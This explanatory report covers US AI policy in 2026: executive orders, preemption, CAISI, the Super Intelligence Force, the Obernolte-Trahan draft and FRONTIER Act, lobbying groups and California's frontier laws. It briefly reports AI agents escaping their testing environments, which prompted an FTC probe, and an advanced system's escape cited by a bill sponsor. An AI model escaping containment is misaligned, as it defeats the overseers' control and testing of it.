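# AI policy and risk governance in the United States: institutions, bills and the people who shape them

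## How AI rules are made in the United States

Congress, the president, federal agencies and the fifty state governments all make artificial intelligence policy in the United States. As of December 2026, Congress has passed no general statute on the risks of advanced AI. The rules for companies that build it come instead from older laws on fraud, exports and crime, presidential orders, the companies' own promises to the White House, and new laws in California, New York and Illinois aimed at developers of the most capable models.

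Those state laws deal mainly with catastrophic risk, the chance that a single incident kills many people or destroys property on a very large scale. That worry became more concrete in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from public use over safety concerns. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos' ability to find security flaws in software, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. The White House, which had set out to free AI from government constraints, began planning a role in vetting new models.

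On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. In the titles of federal bodies since then, "SI" means ordinary AI, whereas in older writing "super intelligence" meant a machine far beyond human ability.

### What each instrument can compel

A statute is the strongest instrument. A bill becomes a statute when both chambers of Congress pass it in identical form and the president signs it, or when two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. A statute can compel private companies to act, punish noncompliance with fines or prison, and create an agency to oversee them. An agency or the Justice Department usually enforces it, and some statutes also let injured people sue. Congress often leaves the detail to an agency, which writes regulations after taking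 public comment. Regulations also bind companies, but only within the authority the statute grants.

Many statutes on other subjects already apply to AI. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said at a September 2025 hearing that "conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, *AI’ve Got a Plan* (2026).

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. Officials who ignore it risk their jobs, and courts can strike it down. Trump's renaming order told agencies what to call AI and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Trump could not write that definition into existing statutes, because only Congress can amend them.

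A president can bind a private company by executive order only if a statute already grants the power. President Joe Biden's October 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. The order required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety-test results to the Commerce Department. A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, and Trump revoked this one on his first day back in office, fifteen months after Biden issued it. Cruz, an ally of the president on AI, told the same 2025 hearing that the executive branch "can only go so far" without Congress.

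Agency guidance explains how officials read and apply the law they already enforce, and departing from it is not in itself illegal. On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance that prosecutors will use to judge compliance programs, the internal systems for preventing and catching wrongdoing, at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. A weak program is not an offense, but it can count against a company that has committed one, because prosecutors weigh the program's quality when they decide whether to charge the company and what penalty to seek. In *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, Smalley (2026) reported that the department disclaimed any role as a "general regulator" of AI in the nine-page memo.

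Voluntary agreements are the least binding way to make AI rules. In September 2026 Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed a one-page safety accord with Trump, while Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. The accord has no penalties and no timeline, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Trump had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by early November his administration had not explained how it would check on them, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The framework that Trump ordered in June 2026, under which developers give the government access to models before release, is also formally voluntary.

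Such promises can still have legal consequences. A company that advertises a promise and then breaks it may have deceived its customers, which is illegal under consumer-protection law. The Justice Department also cited the September accord in its December memo on the internal controls it expects companies to have, so a promise that isn't legally binding may still affect how a prosecutor views a company.

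The government can also influence AI companies through its purchasing. In early 2026, without needing an AI statute, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which effectively blacklisted the company, Axios reported.

### Preemption, floors and ceilings

When federal and state law conflict, the Constitution makes federal law supreme. Preemption is when federal law displaces state law on the same matter, and Congress largely decides how much of it to displace.

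The federal minimum wage is an example of a floor. Congress has set it at $7.25 an hour, and the statute expressly lets states require more. California requires more than twice as much. If Congress had made the minimum wage a ceiling, no state could require employers to pay more than $7.25, and California's higher figure would be void.

Much of the fight over a federal AI law is about whether Congress should set a floor or a ceiling for state rules. A floor lets states adopt stricter rules, and a large state's rules can then become the standard for the whole country, since few companies want to build one product for California and another for everyone else. With a ceiling, no state can add requirements that Congress left out. A bill can also combine the two, for example with a ceiling for rules on safety testing of advanced models and a floor for rules on protecting children.

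The president cannot preempt state law by executive order alone, so the December 2025 order against state AI laws relies mainly on lawsuits and conditions on federal money.

### The federal agencies

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) develops the president's science and technology agenda. Its director, Michael Kratsios, is also the president's science adviser and oversees the AI Action Plan, the administration's 2025 program to speed up AI development and use. OSTP cannot fine or license anyone, so its influence depends on the president's backing and on what it can persuade agencies to do.

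A newer group, the Super Intelligence Force, has also worked on AI policy since October 2026. Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton also holds the title of AI czar. Trump also named Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. The members answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others. Stan noted that the force has neither statutory authority nor a budget. Its members have only the powers of their regular government jobs.

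The Commerce Department, under Secretary Howard Lutnick, does the technical work. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory and standards agency, publishes voluntary testing methods and risk-management guides for companies. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities. In May 2026 the department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

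The Biden administration founded CAISI in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, dropping the word "safety", and by October 2026 had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Bills and commentary from before that autumn use CAISI, which is still the handier name. Administrations can change the center so easily because it has no statute of its own. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) described a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would give it one.

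The center's leadership has also been unsteady. Chris Fall resigned as director in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November the center still had no permanent director. Commerce may also have to share control of the center with the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

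Commerce also includes the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers most export controls. The bureau decides which chips, software and technical data need a license before they go abroad, and a company that ships without a required license risks fines and prosecution. Unlike NIST and CAISI, the bureau has the legal power to stop a company from doing something.

The Justice Department prosecutes federal crimes and represents the government in court, including in suits against states. Todd Blanche was its acting head in July 2026, when Law360 published *Blanche Called Anti-Weaponization Fund 'Mistake,' Per Durbin*. In November the department formed a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and to act as its main link to the Super Intelligence Force (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). The department also has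 a similarly named but separate AI Litigation Task Force, which challenges state AI laws under the December 2025 order.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, which is broad enough to cover AI companies without an AI-specific law. For a first offense, however, the commission can usually get only an order to stop, and the company faces fines if it violates that order. Ferguson has opened an FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, over AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) that escaped their testing environments. He also helps coordinate the government's relations with AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

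### Congress and its committees

An AI bill goes first to a committee, and most bills never get past that stage. The chair decides which bills get a hearing and which go to markup, the session where members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Whoever controls a committee can also subpoena witnesses and documents.

In the Senate, the Commerce Committee has the broadest jurisdiction over AI, including oversight of the FTC. Cruz chairs it until January 2027, and Maria Cantwell of Washington is its senior Democrat. The Judiciary Committee deals with surveillance, competition and civil rights. In the House, Energy and Commerce handles privacy and consumer protection, the Science Committee handles NIST and CAISI, and the Oversight Committee can investigate how agencies buy and use AI.

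Democrats won both chambers in November (Associated Press, *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep*, 2026), so all of these chairs change party in January. Bracy (*Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, 2026) expects more hearings, more demands for technology executives to testify and closer attention to what the FTC chooses not to pursue. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, who is in line to lead Energy and Commerce, has promised to "rein in Big Tech".

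Holding hearings is much easier than passing a law. Revell (2026) pointed out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump keeps his veto. Senate rules have also traditionally required 60 of 100 votes to end debate on most bills. Democrats disagree among themselves too. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want a moratorium on new data centers, while Representative Scott Peters of California has called the AI debate so far "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact".

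Bills on personal data, deceptive AI in elections and safeguards for high-risk systems all failed in the last Democratic Senate, under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, despite support in both parties. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) partly blames the nine private forums that Schumer held instead of public hearings. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg are campaigning for open hearings, and their claim that the private forums contributed to the bills' failure is hard to test because most bills that get a public hearing also fail.

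### Legislatures, governors and attorneys general

States can regulate business within their borders unless federal law preempts them. The legislature passes a bill, the governor signs or vetoes it, and if it becomes law, the state attorney general usually enforces it by suing for civil penalties. Most states elect their attorney general separately from the governor, so the two may belong to different parties and have different priorities.

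A change of attorney general can therefore change what a law means in practice. Texas has just elected a Democrat, Nathan Johnson, to succeed the Republican Ken Paxton, and Bracy was unsure how Johnson would pursue the privacy settlements Paxton had reached with companies. Democrats also flipped governorships and several legislative chambers in November, which may revive stalled AI bills.

Party is a rough guide at best, though. David Stauss, a privacy specialist whom Bracy interviewed, said several Republican-controlled states have passed AI laws in the past two years, but that these are less far-reaching than those in Democratic states. An administration can also put political pressure on state lawmakers without using a legal instrument. Stauss said the Trump administration helped kill bills in Utah and Florida.

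### What counts as a frontier model

Any law on the most capable models has to define which models it covers. The usual legal definition of a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Biden's order used that threshold for its main reporting requirement, and California's law uses it now. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun training, such a model.

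An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. A common estimate of the total for a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of words in its training data. One trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens give about 1.02 × 10^26, just over the line. On chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, that is roughly 70 million hours of chip time. At two dollars an hour the bill comes to about $140 million.

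A law can use the amount of computation spent on training to decide which AI models it covers. A developer knows its computing budget before training starts, so it can tell in advance whether the law will apply, and a regulator can check the amount afterward. More computation has also tended to produce more capable models. Lawmakers would presumably prefer to regulate models by how dangerous they are, but nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities before it exists, and experts dispute the tests.

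The link between computation and ability is loose, and it weakens over time. Better methods get more ability from the same computation, and developers can train a small model on a large one's answers, so a capable model may fall under the threshold. Meanwhile, as chips get cheaper, companies well behind the frontier cross the threshold.

Revenue tests are meant to spare universities and start-ups that might cross the computing threshold from paperwork designed for large companies. California reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But revenue measures a developer's ability to bear the burden of regulation, and a laboratory with rich investors and few customers could build an equally dangerous model under the lighter rules.

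### Timeline

- October 2023: Biden signs his AI order.
- November 2023: The Biden administration announces the US AI Safety Institute within NIST.
- January 2025: Trump revokes the Biden order on his first day in office.
- June 2025: The Commerce Department renames the institute CAISI.
- September 2025: California enacts the first state law on frontier models.
- December 2025: Trump signs an order against state AI laws.
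- May 2026: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agree to federal testing of their models.
- June 2026: Trump orders a voluntary framework for government access to models before release.
- July 2026: CAISI's director resigns, and NIST's director takes over as acting head.
- September 2026: Trump orders agencies to say "super intelligence", and leading AI companies sign his safety accord.
- October 2026: Trump names the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force.
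- 3 November 2026: Democrats win the House and the Senate.
- 3 December 2026: The Justice Department issues guidance on corporate compliance and AI.
- January 2027: The new Congress convenes, with Democrats in control of both chambers.

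## Who shapes AI policy, and what technology-policy directors do

Most members of Congress have no aide who works only on technology. When a long AI bill appears, they rely on outsiders to explain what it would do and how to improve it. Companies, trade associations, think tanks and campaign groups employ specialists to do this, and the White House has its own. Their titles vary. OpenAI has a chief global affairs officer, while the Consumer Federation of America has a director of AI and data privacy. "Technology-policy director" is a convenient name for anyone who decides what an organization will support or oppose in technology law and then argues for that position.

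### The work

The job begins with reading bills closely, because a few words can decide which laws survive. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act to get comments before introducing the bill. The draft would preempt, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Some commentators thought this wording covered only the three state laws on frontier models.

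Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, expected courts to read the phrase more broadly. Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* that no existing preemption law uses it, and that courts have interpreted similar phrases by looking at what a state law does in practice. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which the state had no power to regulate. By the same logic, courts might strike down a state law on children's chatbots if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models.

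Directors then send the sponsors replacement wording and go through it with the aides who drafted the bill. Little about these conversations becomes public, though Bullock mentioned that they had led Trahan's office to signal that it might fix the draft's sections on audits and whistleblowers. Some directors also testify. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was the witness at the September 2025 Senate hearing on the AI Action Plan.

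Others write their own bills and look for a legislator to carry them. In California, outside groups that propose a bill and help draft it are called its sponsors. Encode, a campaign group that began as a youth movement, was a sponsor of the state's 2025 law on frontier models.

Joint letters show lawmakers how many groups share a position. More than 130 organizations signed one letter against the June draft, according to Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress* (2026). The signers accepted that the draft had some worthwhile provisions but called the ban on state regulation "the heart of this proposal," according to the text in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). They wanted a federal floor that states could build on. Because signing a letter takes little effort, a long list of names is better evidence of how widely groups share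 a view than of how hard they will fight for it.

Speaking to the press requires speed. Several groups condemned the 269-page draft on the day it came out. They almost certainly had not studied all of it by then, but most had formed their view of preemption long before.

The hardest part of the job is often deciding whether to back an imperfect bill. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal plan for frontier AI yet published, but that it would do more harm than good as written because it displaced too many state laws. A group has less bargaining power if it endorses such a bill early, but may lose the chance to improve the bill if it rejects it outright.

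### How the job differs by employer

A White House policy director advances a position the president has already chosen. Trump's December 2025 order directed Kratsios and David Sacks, then the president's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, to work with Congress on a law preempting state AI rules. The order exempted state laws on child safety, data-center infrastructure and state purchasing, according to DC Journal. Kratsios and Sacks could negotiate the details but could not drop preemption without Trump's approval.

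Congressional aides do similar work with less public credit, since their work appears under the member's name. Trahan's office published a guide identifying state laws the draft would displace, including a California requirement that developers summarize their training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). An office also has to find votes. According to Bullock, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption before Trahan agreed, and Trahan joined because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model.

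A company's policy director speaks for a business that the law would regulate, as Chris Lehane does at OpenAI. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, July 2026) promotes what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism," in which states work out common rules that Congress then adopts for the whole country.

Trade associations represent many companies, often competitors, so they tend to focus on burdens that all their members dislike. Patrick Hedger is director of policy at NetChoice, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon. He warned that the June draft's audits and data-sharing rules could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

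Think tanks have donors to please but no members. Their influence depends largely on whether officials find their analysis useful. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology went through OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law and asked what Congress would have to build to make each provision work.

Campaign groups try to change how politically risky a position is for a politician. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). In the week of the draft's release, ARI began running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

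### OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law

OpenAI published its proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), two days before the draft came out. It shows how detailed a company policy team's proposals to Congress can be. It recommends that Congress turn the common parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models into national law. Developers would publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, secure their models against theft, protect whistleblowers and pay for a yearly independent audit. Congress would then preempt state laws on the same risks, but states could still regulate other matters, such as the protection of young people.

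OpenAI also wants a stronger CAISI. Once the center had enough skilled staff, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and if the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

In the markup, Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, identified the order of events as the main weakness. Congress can displace state laws in a day, but there are no agreed methods yet for measuring some of the dangers the federal regime would cover, such as loss of control over a model. The country could therefore lose working state laws years before the replacement works. Khan also noted that an evaluator that cannot block a release, and whose deadline can lapse, is only as effective as its staff and equipment allow. In its text, OpenAI partly anticipates this second problem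 by asking for money and staff first, but it does not tie any date for preemption to that condition.

Eight days later, Anthropic's policy team proposed a framework that, as Khan summarized it, would have the government test advanced models much as the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft, with the power to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. Both companies want federal testing, but only Anthropic's plan would let officials overrule a developer.

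### What the organizations want and who pays for them

The main disagreement is between groups that want to keep state laws and groups that would trade some of them for a federal system. People who worry about catastrophic risk work on both sides.

| Organization | Kind | What it wants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Campaign group | No federal ban on state AI laws |
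| Encode | Campaign group | Binding safety rules, with narrow preemption at most |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Lobbying arm of a research nonprofit | Binding rules against catastrophic risk |
| Institute for Law & AI | Legal think tank | A capable federal regulator, with narrow preemption |
| AVERI | Think tank | Outside audits of all frontier developers |
| Fathom | Nonprofit | Competing private verifiers that the government can rely on |
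| Foundation for American Innovation | Right-leaning think tank | One light national standard, with private verifiers |
| TechFreedom | Free-market think tank | Few new duties, with attention to free speech |
| R Street Institute | Free-market think tank | A pause on new AI regulation |
| NetChoice | Trade association | A national standard without intrusive audits |
| Public Citizen | Consumer group | Federal protections that states can exceed |
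| Consumer Federation of America | Consumer group | Federal protections that states can exceed |
| OpenAI | Developer | One national law and federal tests without a veto |
| Anthropic | Developer | Federal tests with a veto |

Some of these positions have appeared in bills. Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. In September 2026, Newsom signed a bill backed by Fathom that created California's system for certifying independent AI evaluators (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On the free-market side, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute proposed a moratorium on AI regulation in 2024, a year before Republicans in Congress tried to impose one on the states.

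Members' dues pay for NetChoice, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay for their own policy teams. The nonprofits rely mainly on donations and generally do not have to name their donors publicly, so any account of their funding is incomplete. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is among the better documented. The Decoder reported that it had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026, some of it from employees of AI companies. Its donors include Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company and the foundation Coefficient Giving, according to AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, a summary of a Fortune report. The AI Underwriting Company sells insurance for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in reliable audits. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has also been a major donor to the Center for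 AI Safety.

A group's donors are a poor guide to its position. Public Citizen refuses corporate money, but the organizations Google has listed as receiving its funding include both TechFreedom, which opposes most new regulation, and Public Knowledge, a consumer group that supports much of it.

### Seven weeks from draft to bill

Lobbying over the bill's text was unusually well recorded in the weeks between the June draft and its successor. On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released the draft with four colleagues, two from each party, and asked for comments before formal introduction (Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026)). Their offer to safety advocates included published frameworks, incident reports and audits by independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the government would license to judge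 a developer's precautions. In return, states would have to accept the three-year preemption. The White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

Democrats on the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the draft the same day (*House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft*, 2026). ARI's Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. J.B. Branch, technology policy counsel at Public Citizen, called the draft "disastrous" (*Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*). Ben Winters, who directs AI and data privacy at the Consumer Federation of America, objected that it would often stop states from protecting people while creating only a "weak and convoluted regulatory state" in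 Washington (*CFA Statement on the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026"*, 2026).

Opposition to preemption crossed party lines. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter," and the presidents of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions gave the bill a "hard no," the Washington Examiner reported. More than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove the preemption clause, according to AI Brief's summary of Axios' reporting, *Trahan faces backlash over federal AI regulation draft* (2026).

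Other complaints were about the federal rules. NetChoice thought the audits were too aggressive. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, supported them but opposed preemption. Branch doubted that the government would have enough staff to enforce anything. Bullock thought the audit section did not make clear what would happen to a developer with inadequate precautions. He also wanted the whistleblower section to protect employees who report serious dangers even when no one has broken a law.

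Obernolte and Trahan introduced the revised bill on 23 July with the same four colleagues. They named it the FRONTIER Act and dropped the draft's material on schools, jobs and research. The table compares the *Section-by-Section Summary* that Trahan's office published for the draft with the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) it published for the bill.

| Subject | Draft, 4 June | FRONTIER Act, 23 July |
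| --- | --- | --- |
| State laws displaced | Laws specifically regulating AI model development | Developers' duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
| Duration of preemption | Three years | No end date |
| Audits | IVOs check compliance and judge precautions at developers with over $500 million in revenue | Yearly compliance audits for large developers, with continuing IVO assessment only for the very largest |
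| Federal office | CAISI, with $100 million a year for 2027–2029 | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, with no funding specified |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation for reporting violations of federal AI law | No provision |
| Emergencies | No power to halt a model | Commerce can suspend or restrict a model |

The revised audit rules classify developers by both revenue and spending. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion over the same period. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, so the assessment has a more definite consequence than it had in the draft. The revised rules also require fewer companies to have an IVO, which some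 in the industry may have welcomed.

The new preemption clause is much narrower and addresses the critics' most common complaint. Bullock had written that replacing state rules on catastrophic risk with federal rules on the same subjects would be a "very reasonable compromise," and the new clause comes close to that. But it drops the three-year limit, so states will not automatically regain the power to write their own rules if the federal ones turn out to be weak.

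*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the sponsors for creating the new under secretary's post with a single line in the bill's definitions, even though they put the under secretary in charge of licensing verifiers and writing regulations, some due within 180 days. In June, the sponsors had set out CAISI's structure and duties at length.

The bill was a setback on whistleblower protection from the advocates' point of view. Trahan's office had signaled that it might strengthen the section, but the sponsors then left it out. Committee jurisdiction may have been the reason. Trahan's office described the bill as the Commerce-focused part of the draft, and rules on employer retaliation commonly go to a committee that handles labor law.

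### Who endorsed the bill, and what that proves

Within a week, Lori Trahan's office had collected praise from across the policy world in *What They're Saying*. Nat Purser, AVERI's director of US policy, had been worried by the June draft but called its successor the "strongest ai safety proposal to date." Samuel Hammond, AI policy director at the Foundation for American Innovation, liked it for being "light-touch." The bill can appeal to both because it puts heavy duties on a handful of companies and leaves everyone else alone. Purser and Hammond also both favor outside verification.

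Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, also praised the verifiers, which Fathom promotes. Bullock called the measure "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" but warned that it would be hard to pass. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, welcomed the revision but said important issues remained. AVERI separately asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready, which would prevent the kind of gap that Khan had found in OpenAI's blueprint.

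The best evidence that the rewrite won people over is Public Knowledge's change of position. The group opposed the draft in June because the preemption clause reached too far. After the sponsors narrowed the clause, the group's senior policy counsel, Nicholas Garcia, called the FRONTIER Act the best proposal so far, as Lori Trahan's office recounted in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. Trahan credited the group's feedback for much of the improvement, but it is hard to tell whether Public Knowledge caused the change, since scores of other groups had made the same complaint.

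OpenAI may also deserve some credit. Two days before the draft appeared, the company had proposed in its blueprint that federal law preempt state laws on frontier risks but leave the protection of young people to the states. The July clause is closer to that proposal than the June clause was. OpenAI's policy team and some of the company's critics may have pushed the sponsors toward the same wording, and the public record does not show how much influence each had.

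Events also gave the sponsors reasons to change the text. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model, and Bullock cited the episode as proof that the government needed clearer legal powers. In the week the bill was introduced, an advanced AI system escaped from its developer's testing environment. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the sponsors, cited that escape in a release from Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In the same release, Representative Scott Peters credited researchers, experts and civil-society advocates with improving the bill. He may well be right, but sponsors who need allies also have good reason to thank them in public.

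It is also possible that Obernolte and Trahan asked for more preemption in June than they expected to keep. Sponsors often leave themselves something to concede, and outsiders cannot tell a planned concession from one won by a campaign.

The list of endorsements is also limited because Trahan's office chose whom to include. ARI, Public Citizen, the unions, NetChoice and the AI developers are missing. Some may have opposed the bill, and others may have said nothing or given a statement that the office did not use. Counting support fairly would require the letters and meeting notes that congressional offices seldom release.

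Policy directors supported the bill, but it had not passed Congress by early September. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded its referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July and no later action. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so if it has not become law by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January 2027.

### Movement between government, companies and advocacy

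People in AI policy change employers often, and they take their contacts and habits of thought with them. Kratsios was the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, then an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. He returned to the White House in 2025. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left government in February 2025 and joined Anthropic soon afterward. Dean Ball went from a think tank to the White House in April 2025, helped write the AI Action Plan, and had left for the Foundation for American Innovation by the end of that summer.

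Miles Brundage began at the Energy Department's research agency, moved to Oxford University and later led policy research at OpenAI, according to *Miles Brundage*, a profile by IFP, the think tank where Brundage is a fellow. In 2025, Brundage co-founded AVERI to argue for independent safety audits of AI companies, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Having worked at a developer helps with auditing, since an auditor has to know which records to ask for. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage defined auditing as checking developers' safety claims as well as evaluating their systems.

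Some people leave a company to criticize it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." His resignation went viral. Lau and colleagues reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called later that month for the industry to slow down, but they did not establish that Coxon's resignation prompted the call.

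Government has a practical reason to welcome people from industry, which employs most of those who know how to build and test frontier models. In its blueprint, OpenAI asked for faster hiring at CAISI and for temporary tours of duty that would bring AI researchers into government. But an official who expects to return to a company may be reluctant to act against its interests. Lawmakers can limit what temporary staff may decide. The June draft required temporary fellows doing AI work for an agency, and the agency's head, to certify that the fellows would not perform functions reserved for government officials. Obernolte and Trahan left that requirement out of the FRONTIER Act.

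## The case for state laws

The first argument for state AI laws is that Congress has not passed one. When Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed his state's law on frontier models on 6 July 2026, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but that many were "captive to special interests," the Daily Herald reported. Gavin Newsom made a similar point when he signed California's law in September 2025. His signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, claimed a role for the state beyond its borders, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework." Pritzker was a little unfair to Congress, since Obernolte and Trahan had published their draft a month earlier. But a draft has no legal force, and supporters of state laws can point to privacy as a precedent. Illinois regulated the collection of fingerprints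 and face scans in 2008 and California passed a general privacy law in 2018, while privacy bills in Congress kept failing.

Supporters also value the chance to try different rules. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a "laboratory" for new policies without risk to the rest of the country, and the think tank Brookings called California the "test bed" for rules on frontier models. If a state's rule fails, its legislature can repeal it and other states can decline to copy it. A bad federal statute would bind everyone, and Congress rarely revisits a subject quickly.

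States also have experienced enforcers. Every state has a law against deceptive business practices, and its attorney general can use that law against an AI company as against any other. Many of these laws allow fines for a first offense, which the FTC can seldom seek. In 2024 Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton used his state's existing deceptive practices law to reach a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a company he accused of exaggerating the accuracy of AI software it sold to hospitals.

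State legislatures had more than 1,500 AI bills before them in 2026, after passing 150 in 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) noted that most of the hundreds of state AI laws already enacted place no duties on companies that build or use AI, and instead do things like create study committees or guide schools. The three laws on frontier models are among the exceptions.

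### How the frontier laws came about

California's first attempt went much further than its current law. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047, which mainly covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down and hire an auditor every year. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused such harm.

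Technology companies campaigned against the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, reports in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) that he thought the bill too broad and not properly based on risk. Critics also warned that its fixed computing threshold might make it obsolete, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

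Newsom then convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025 and recommended what it called a "trust but verify" approach. Developers, who know most about their models, would design and disclose their own precautions, and the government would get the means to check them. Wiener wrote SB 53 to put the group's recommendations into law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the new bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than its predecessor. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

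SB 53 uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047, so the complaint about thresholds still applies. But exceeding the threshold now has milder consequences. A developer has to publish and report, whereas under SB 1047 it could have been sued for failing to take care. SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether lawmakers should update the definitions.

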